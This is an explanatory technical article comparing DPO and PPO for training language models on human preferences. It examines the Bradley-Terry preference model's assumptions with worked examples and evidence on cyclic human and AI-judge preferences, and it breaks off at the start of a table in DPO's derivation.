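# DPO versus PPO: how the Bradley-Terry preference assumption limits direct preference optimisation

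## What do DPO and PPO do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two methods for adjusting a language model using human judgements about which of two responses is better. Both come late in training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers written by people, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Good example answers are slow and expensive to write, and it is often easier for people to say which of two answers they prefer.

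In this literature, a language model is called a *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. The preferred response is usually written $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.

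*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, for which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of noise or real disagreement.

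### The shared objective

Both methods start from the same statement of what a good policy is:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score that a reward function $r$ gives the policy's responses to prompts $x$ drawn from the collection $\mathcal{D}$. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given increase in divergence. If the policy raises a response's probability from 1% under the reference policy to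 4%, that response adds $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.4\beta$, to the penalty each time the policy produces it, and its reward has to be high enough to offset that.

The penalty is included because $r$ is normally a learned estimate of what people like, and it is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives this reason and adds that without the penalty a policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

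PPO climbs towards the maximum of this objective by trial and error. DPO relies on a formula for where the maximum lies.

### RLHF with PPO, step by step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a general reinforcement learning method and tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues, building on earlier work on text summarisation, later made it the last stage of the language-model training pipeline now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

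The pipeline begins with a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into word probabilities, and had it output a single number instead. They then trained it on the preference pairs with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss is where the Bradley-Terry model of preferences enters RLHF. Only the difference between two scores matters to it, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because training the larger reward model could be unstable. Once the reward model exists, the human labels have done their work. The 31,000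 prompts in the PPO stage of InstructGPT carry no labels at all.

Next the policy writes fresh responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model reads each finished response and scores it. The KL penalty comes in at this point, token by token. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets it out, every token $y_t$ receives the reward

$$-\beta\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big),$$

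where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before $y_t$, and the last token receives the reward model's score on top. Added up over a response, these rewards come to the score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies, and the average of that sum is the shared objective. Typical values of $\beta$ are small. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used 0.05, and 0.0325 with their larger reward models.

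A response may run to hundreds of tokens and still earn only one score, which leaves open which tokens deserve the credit. PPO handles this with a second trained network, the value network $V$. From the prompt and the response so far, it predicts the reward still to come. The *advantage* of a token, $\hat{A}_t$, measures how much better things look after the token than $V$ predicted before it. The building block is

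$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $r_t$ the reward at token $t$, $s_t$ the prompt plus everything written before that token, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. If the prediction stands at 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, and there is no discount and no reward on the token itself, then $\delta_t$ is 0.3. Most implementations take a weighted sum of $\delta_t$ and the terms that follow it, under the name of generalised advantage estimation. Ouyang and colleagues started the value network from a copy of the reward model, and training then fits it to the rewards that actually arrive.

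Then comes the update that gives PPO its name. PPO adjusts $\theta$ to increase

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the parameters that produced the batch, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over all tokens in it. The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it, so it starts at 1. (Schulman and colleagues write it $r_t$, which is easily confused with the reward in RLHF.) The function $\mathrm{clip}$ limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2.

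Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage. Raising its probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.12, after which the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.08. The minimum in the formula covers the case where an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so its full gradient pushes the probability back up.

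The clip is meant to make several passes over one batch safe, since generating fresh responses takes a lot of computation. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was −0.39 without the clip and 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. The best version with a KL penalty in place of the clip scored 0.74. These results aren't evidence about language models, but they explain why people adopted the clipped version.

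After a few passes over the batch, the policy generates a new one and the cycle repeats. The clip and the KL penalty in RLHF both restrain the policy. The clip limits how far one round of updates can move it from the policy that generated the current batch, so the point of comparison changes with every batch. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which stays fixed. Many small clipped steps can add up to a large change, which only the KL penalty discourages.

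All this takes four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets rid of the last of them. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when only the final token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath runs, and compares each with its siblings. The advantage of every token in response $i$ is

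$$\hat{A}_{i} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In GRPO, if four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but moves the KL penalty from the token rewards into the loss. It uses less memory than PPO, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it usually needs many more responses per prompt.

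Once the reward model is trained, PPO and GRPO do not use preference pairs. They use a numerical reward for each response, which can instead come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### DPO in outline

DPO replaces the whole cycle with one loss on stored preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat{r}_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

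Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss above, but it replaces the reward model's score with the *implicit reward* $\hat{r}_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference policy's. The argument for this substitution relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

Each DPO training step computes the log-probability of both responses in a stored pair under the policy and the reference policy, combines the four numbers into a loss, and updates the policy by ordinary gradient descent. The policy generates no text during training, and there is no reward model or value network. The reference policy's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them.

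When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training then widens the gap between the two rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other opens a gap of only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers the first. A 73% chance requires a gap of 1, which means the ratio of their probabilities must shift by a factor of about 22,000. In a response of several hundred tokens, small changes to each token's probability can add up to a shift that large.

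Ideally, according to Rafailov and colleagues, one samples both responses in each pair from the reference policy and then collects labels. But they expected people to also reuse public datasets, where another model wrote the responses. If that model is not available to serve as the reference policy, they advise fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses first and using the result as the reference policy, which reduces the mismatch with the model that wrote the responses.

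### Differences that travel together

"DPO versus PPO" normally means one package against another, and the packages differ in at least three respects that have no necessary connection.

One difference between DPO and PPO is whether the reward is explicit or implicit. PPO uses an explicit reward model, which is separate from the policy, so it can be larger or smaller than the policy and can score responses that nobody has labelled. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy itself, so changing one changes the other.

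PPO and DPO also differ in where their training responses come from. PPO trains on-policy, on responses that the current policy has just written (or wrote a few updates ago), while DPO in its original form is offline and trains on a fixed set of response pairs. Whether those pairs are on-policy depends on the model being trained. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the DPO pairs for its OLMo 2 1B model by sampling from its own SFT version of that model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reused these pairs on a range of other models, for which they are off-policy. Even a model trained on pairs it wrote itself drifts away from them as training proceeds.

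*DeepSeekMath* illustrates fairly cleanly why this matters, using a method simpler than either DPO or PPO. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning generates answers to mathematical questions and trains the model on the correct ones. The researchers tried two versions on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, one using answers from the initial SFT model and the other using answers from the current model as it trained. The two versions performed equally well early on, while the current model was still much like the initial one, but later the version using the current model's answers did clearly better.

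DPO can also use fresh responses. In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses and a person or another model labels them, but the loss stays the same.

Third, DPO and PPO differ in where they assume a model of preferences. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model in the loss that trains the policy, while standard RLHF uses it one stage earlier, in the loss that trains the reward model. If a rule-based check supplies the reward instead, there are no preferences to model.

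| Method | Reward | Responses | Where Bradley-Terry enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | implicit | stored | the policy's loss |
| Online DPO | implicit | fresh | the policy's loss |
| PPO or GRPO with a standard reward model | explicit | fresh | the reward model's loss |
| PPO or GRPO with a rule-based check | a program's verdict | fresh | nowhere |

An experiment that compares the first row with the third changes every column at once. If PPO performs better, the result alone doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the separate reward model, the fresh responses or where the Bradley-Terry assumption is applied.

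### Where each method is in use

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023, with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, DPO took off that October with a model called Zephyr-β, after people spent some months working out that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant of it. Its appeal was mostly practical, since anyone with ordinary training code and a public dataset could try it. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning does slightly better in controlled comparisons, but that developers kept using DPO because it lets them test new data quickly, and data often matter far more than the algorithm.

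DPO avoids a considerable amount of computing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Ai2's model family of that name, reports that reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 20 machines to write responses and 8 to train on them, and that the 8 spent three quarters of their time waiting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, writing responses took roughly 14 times as much computing as training did.

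Ai2 uses both methods, one after the other. The pipeline in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The RLVR stage uses PPO for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and GRPO for the 32-billion one. Olmo 3 keeps the same order but uses a modified GRPO for all models, with rewards from answer checkers, code tests and, for open-ended chat, a language model acting as judge. Its DPO pairs differ considerably from the human comparisons of 2022. For the reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred response from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and every rejected one from the 0.6-billion version, so the label records only which model wrote the text.

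*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) also applied both DPO and GRPO to its Hebrew model, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of a modern training recipe. OpenAI offers DPO as a commercial service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs per run.

NVIDIA seems to have moved the other way. Its training outline for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists SFT, RLVR, RLHF and distillation from several specialised teacher models, but not DPO. Its recent RLHF stages do not use the classic Bradley-Terry reward model either. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA prefers a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment, on the grounds that it generalises better and is harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model of this kind compares every pair of the policy's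 responses to a prompt.

Full PPO, which includes a value network, has become uncommon in these published recipes, and OLMo 2 is the latest of them to use it. DeepSeek had already adopted GRPO by the time of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most current work keeps only PPO's sampling loop and some version of its clipping.

Some recent reinforcement learning runs also use little or no KL penalty. Dicta-LM 3.0 kept a small one, with a coefficient of 0.01. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, calling this common practice, and saw no instability or over-optimisation as a result. The runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), from November, have none. DPO cannot drop the penalty, because setting its coefficient $\beta$ to zero makes the loss equal $\log 2$ for every policy, which leaves no training signal. So in a pipeline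 like Olmo 3's, the DPO stage is still based on the shared objective, including the reference policy, while the reinforcement learning stage after it maximises reward alone.

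## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume, and do real preferences fit it?

The loss that trains DPO's policy and the loss that trains a standard reward model both come from a model much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce arrived at the same rule from a theory of choice, in which people pick each option with a probability proportional to its worth. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$, the model is

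$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),$$

where $y\succ y'$ means that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $r$ is the score of a response, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. A gap of zero between the scores gives a preference of 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Solving for the gap gives

$$\log\frac{P(y\succ y'\mid x)}{P(y'\succ y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-r(x,y').$$

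The left-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. If people prefer $y$ three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are $\log 3$, about 1.1. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

The formula also implies an account of how annotators compare responses, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In this account, each response has one true score, and every annotator perceives that score with some personal error and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a slightly different model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.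 The choice of distribution is less worrying than the assumptions that each response has a single true score shared by all annotators and that the errors have the same spread for every pair of responses.

### Log-odds have to add up

Take three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}+\log\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}+\log\frac{P(C\succ A)}{P(A\succ C)}=0,$$

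because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the converse also holds. If the sum is zero around every triangle of responses, there are scores that reproduce all the preferences. The idea of the proof is short. Pick any response as the zero point and let every other response's score be its log-odds against that one. The triangle condition then forces the log-odds between any two responses to equal the difference between their scores. (The log-odds must be finite, so no preference can be exactly 0% or 100%.)

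Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so under the Bradley-Terry model the odds of A over C must be about 9.3 to 1, or 90%. If people actually prefer A to C 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures.

These preferences are coherent. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, which satisfies transitivity in its usual form, since that only rules out majority preferences that run in a circle. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes how strong the third preference must be, given the other two, so 97% for A over C would violate it just as 75% does. A larger network does not help, as Wills and colleagues stress, because the restriction comes from giving each response a single score.

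### Pooling people breaks the model

Preference data usually combine the judgements of many annotators, and the combined data can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when each annotator's choices fit it. This happens, for example, when half the annotators score A, B and C as 3, 0 and −3 and the other half choose at random.

| Preference | First half | Second half | Pooled | Model's prediction from the first two rows |
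|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95% | 50% | 73% | |
| B over C | 95% | 50% | 73% | |
| A over C | 99.8% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Because half the annotators are indifferent, no pooled preference can exceed 75%, however strongly the other half feels. Bradley-Terry can't represent this cap because its score gaps add up. If the first response beats the second 73% of the time, and the second beats the third 73% of the time, the first must beat the third 88% of the time. This mismatch arises even though the annotators differ only in how much they care, and none disagree about which response is best.

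Pooling annotators with opposed tastes can make the model fit even worse. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the standard case, in which three raters rank the options as a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The three log-odds are 0.69 each and sum to 2.08, whereas Bradley-Terry requires them to sum to zero. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and misses every preference in the data. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in voting in 1785.

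### Which data sets fit the model

The examples so far start from people's preferences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start instead from the data set, which they treat as a distribution over prompts, winners and losers. For any two responses, the data imply a preference probability, which is the share of their comparisons that the first response wins. The researchers ask when Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these probabilities.

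Their theorem has two halves. If the winner and the loser are independent of each other once the prompt is given, the model fits. To see why, let $p_+(y\mid x)$ be the probability of drawing $y$ as the winner and $p_-(y\mid x)$ the probability of drawing it as the loser. The odds that $y$ is the winner when it meets $y'$ are then

$$\frac{p_+(y\mid x)\,p_-(y'\mid x)}{p_+(y'\mid x)\,p_-(y\mid x)},$$

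and the logarithm of this is a difference of scores, with $r(x,y)=\log p_+(y\mid x)-\log p_-(y\mid x)$. The other half runs in the opposite direction but is weaker. If the model fits, some distribution with independent winners and losers produces the same preference probabilities, though it need not be the distribution that produced the data. For instance, if a developer samples two responses from one policy and an annotator who obeys the model labels them, the winner and loser are generally not independent. The model fits anyway.

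Developers can check whether the way their preference pairs were made suits the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues single out pairs in which somebody wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one. The winner then depends heavily on the loser, so the model may well be wrong for such data. At the other extreme, one generator writes all the good responses and another writes all the bad ones. The Olmo 3 pairs are close to this pattern, with winners from a large Qwen model and losers from a small one. If the two models write independently and nobody filters the pairs by comparing the responses, the Bradley-Terry model holds by construction. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the large model to its probability under the small one. Because this fit comes from how the pairs were generated, it isn't evidence that human preferences follow the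 Bradley-Terry model.

Many data sets cannot contradict the model. Sun and colleagues note that in typical preference data each response appears in only one comparison. Some set of scores will therefore match whatever preferences the data contain. The assumption matters when the trained network predicts a preference between two responses that nobody compared. Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT do compare three or more responses with one another, but a single person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if that person's separate judgements of each pair would have formed one. A proper test needs repeated judgements of every pair in a small set, and the best experiments of this kind come from psychology.

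### Human choices between gambles

In the classic experiment, Tversky (1969, *Intransitivity of Preferences*) offered Harvard undergraduates five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, gamble e paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24, and the other three were evenly spaced between them. Students saw the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected them to ignore small differences in probability and choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose e, the safer gamble. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had each of them judge all ten pairs 20 times over five weeks.

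One student, offered pairs of gambles from a set of five, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these odds multiply, so the student should choose a over e more than 99% of the time, but they did so only 15% of the time. The five gambles won 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40 of their 80 comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are almost equal and give each gamble a 44% to 56% chance of being chosen in any pair. The fitted model therefore describes the student as nearly indifferent, although their preferences were strong and fairly regular.

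Six of the eight students violated transitivity in the choices they made most often. Another student explained afterwards that he chose by payoff when the differences between gambles were small and by probability when they were large, and was not sure whether this could lead to a cycle. The effect depended on how far apart the probabilities were. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met Tversky's screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he increased the differences in probability.

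Later researchers have disputed what these results show. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne argued in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one student's violation was significant under the correct distribution. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued that a person's ranking may be consistent at every moment but change over time, and that averaging over those moments can produce a cycle for the same reason that averaging over voters can. They illustrated this with an academic who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day.

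If choices come from a changing but always consistent ranking, they have to satisfy a triangle inequality,

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)-P(A\succ C)\le 1.$$

When Regenwetter and colleagues tested this, only one of Tversky's eight students violated it significantly. Four of 107 data sets from other experiments, each pooling many participants, also did. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles, again with 20 repetitions per pair. Of the 54 data sets, two violated it significantly, both from the same person. *Risky decision making*, an article on a related mechanism for intransitive choice, reports that several recent studies also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

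This is decent evidence against widespread irrationality, but it gives little support to the Bradley-Terry model, because the triangle inequality is a much looser condition. If someone prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the triangle inequality allows any rate from 50% upwards for A over C, while the Bradley-Terry model allows only 90%. The student whose choices run from 75% and 85% down to 15% passes the test comfortably, with a p-value of 0.34. If Regenwetter and colleagues are right that people's rankings shift from moment to moment, then each person resembles a pool of annotators, and pooling is one of the reasons preferences fail to fit the model.

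More recent work suggests that some cycles are nevertheless real. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preference from noise. People choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent. So if a person chooses A over B more often than the reverse, among fast choices as well as overall, noise is an unlikely explanation. The method counts A as preferred only if, for every time limit, the person chooses A within that limit at least as often as B.

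They applied this to two existing experiments on gambles, one with 60 participants who made 960 choices each and one with 30 who made 200 each. The method cannot determine every preference, but among the loops of gambles where it could, an average of 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were genuine cycles. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the first and from 0% to 50% in the second. The conclusion assumes that stronger preferences produce faster choices, which a lot of evidence supports.

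All of these experiments use gambles, mostly ones designed to provoke cycles, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would have cyclic preferences among answers to a question. But the mechanism seems relevant, because answers also differ in several ways at once, such as accuracy, length and tone. An annotator may well overlook a small difference in accuracy between two answers but not a large one.

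### Disagreement and ties

The Bradley-Terry model predicts some disagreement between annotators, so disagreement alone isn't evidence against the model, though it is often cited as such. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the scores of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and annotators follow the model exactly, only about 67% of labels favour the response with the higher score. With a variance of 10, the figure is 84%.

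InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, this would mean a preference of about 84% on each pair, since two people who each choose the favourite 84% of the time agree about 73% of the time. At least two situations could produce this rate. The contractors might all share the same scores and make random errors, or 84% of them might always rank three responses A, B, C while the other 16% always rank them C, B, A. Both situations give the same agreement on A against B and on B against C. But in the second, 84% of contractors also prefer A to C, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts about 96%. An agreement rate is not enough to distinguish the two situations. That would require several annotators to compare each of the three pairs, and published agreement figures rarely come from such a design.

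The model also does not allow for ties, because it assigns all the probability to one response or the other winning. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, to avoid ties, the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses before running DPO, and the Qwen2 team had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses. Chen and colleagues object that this throws away judgements that were expensive to collect.

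Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties a probability. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two responses falls below a threshold $\alpha$. This changes the probability of a win from $\sigma(d)$ to $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, where $d$ is the gap between the scores. Davidson's 1970 version makes ties most likely between responses with equal scores but keeps the ratio of wins to losses at $e^{d}$.

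Ties probably do little damage to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If Davidson is right, the data left after discarding ties fit it exactly. Under Rao and Kupper's version, suppose that equal responses tie half the time, as Chen and colleagues assume, and that annotators who may not declare a tie flip a coin. If A, B and C are each one point apart, people then choose A over B 68% of the time, and B over C equally often. From those rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that they choose A over C 82% of the time, while the true figure is 83%. This error is tiny compared with those from pooling. A hard threshold, below which people see no difference at all, would do more harm, because many differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

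### Language models as judges

Many preference labels now come from language models, and these labels can also form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers to questions, reports how often each of three models chose one answer over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Deciding the three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

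These cycles are more common when the choice is difficult. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from different models, and its judgements generally became less transitive as the models came closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout, which the paper attributes to its inability to tell good answers from bad, so that its choices reflect biases instead. The paper measured non-transitivity both by counting cycles and with a continuous score that reflects the strength of each preference. In two of its four scenarios, the counts were identical but the scores differed. A count of cycles misses preferences of 80%, 70% and 75%, which form no cycle but still do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, so the figures above are better read as a lower limit on how often judges depart from it.

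One of those biases is position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the choices of 20 models on questions from the website Quora and found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Models with a strong position bias were more likely to have cycles. Among the 14 models without one, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. So the trend probably reflects both steadier preferences and less position bias. Rewording the instructions does not seem to solve the problem. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement, and proposes filtering the judge's training data instead.

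Pooling may explain some of the rest. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's choices as a mixture of several internally consistent rankings, and recovers those rankings from choices that look incoherent together. This is essentially Regenwetter's account of human choice applied to a language model. Both imply that a single score per item fits the mixture badly, even if it would fit each ranking well.

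Preference labels can form a cycle when they come from a judge model that compares two responses side by side, but not when they come from a reward model that scores each response separately, as in the Qwen2 recipe. Separate scores always put the responses in order. However, if the higher-scoring response always wins, every preference is 100%, so the log-odds are infinite and no finite Bradley-Terry scores can match them exactly.

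### The case for the model

Despite this, the Bradley-Terry model became the default for good reasons. To describe preferences among nine responses to a prompt, it needs only nine scores, one of which can be set to zero, while a model with no assumptions would need 36 probabilities, one for each pair. Because each score belongs to a single response, a trained network can also score responses that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues prove that, if a true score exists and is a reasonably smooth function of the text's features, a network trained this way approaches the true scores, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate. The Bradley-Terry model also has a good record in ranking chatbots, where one leaderboard used more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 chatbots. Ranking chatbots is easier because each one had over 26,000 comparisons on average, while a response in a preference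 data set usually has one.

Sun and colleagues also argue that for many purposes the probabilities needn't be right. If a developer uses a reward model to choose the best of 16 responses, the model only needs to give better responses higher scores, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the choice the same. On this view, predicting a 90% chance that A beats C when the true figure is 75% is harmless, because A still scores higher than C.

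I think this argument is sound for picking the best of a batch, but it has two limits. It assumes there is a true order to recover, which cycles and conflicting annotators put in doubt. It also considers only order, while the objective that PPO and DPO share weighs reward against the KL penalty, so the size of a reward gap determines how far the policy should move. Doubling every score, for example, preserves the order but has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

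## How does DPO's derivation use the Bradley-Terry model?

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that DPO shares with PPO and find the policy that maximises it for a given reward. They then rearrange the formula to give the reward for a given policy. Finally, they put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model to predict which response people prefer, which gives a loss on preference pairs. The steps before this last one don't use the Bradley-Terry model and hold for any reward function, whatever people's preferences look like.

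### From a reward to its best policy

For a single prompt $x$, the shared objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The solution is a reweighted version of the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

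Each response's reference probability grows or shrinks by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the results sum to 1. To see that this is the maximum, take logarithms to get $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$ and put that in place of $r$ in the objective. The reference policy drops out, which leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

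The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$.

Here is a prompt with three possible responses and $\beta=1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
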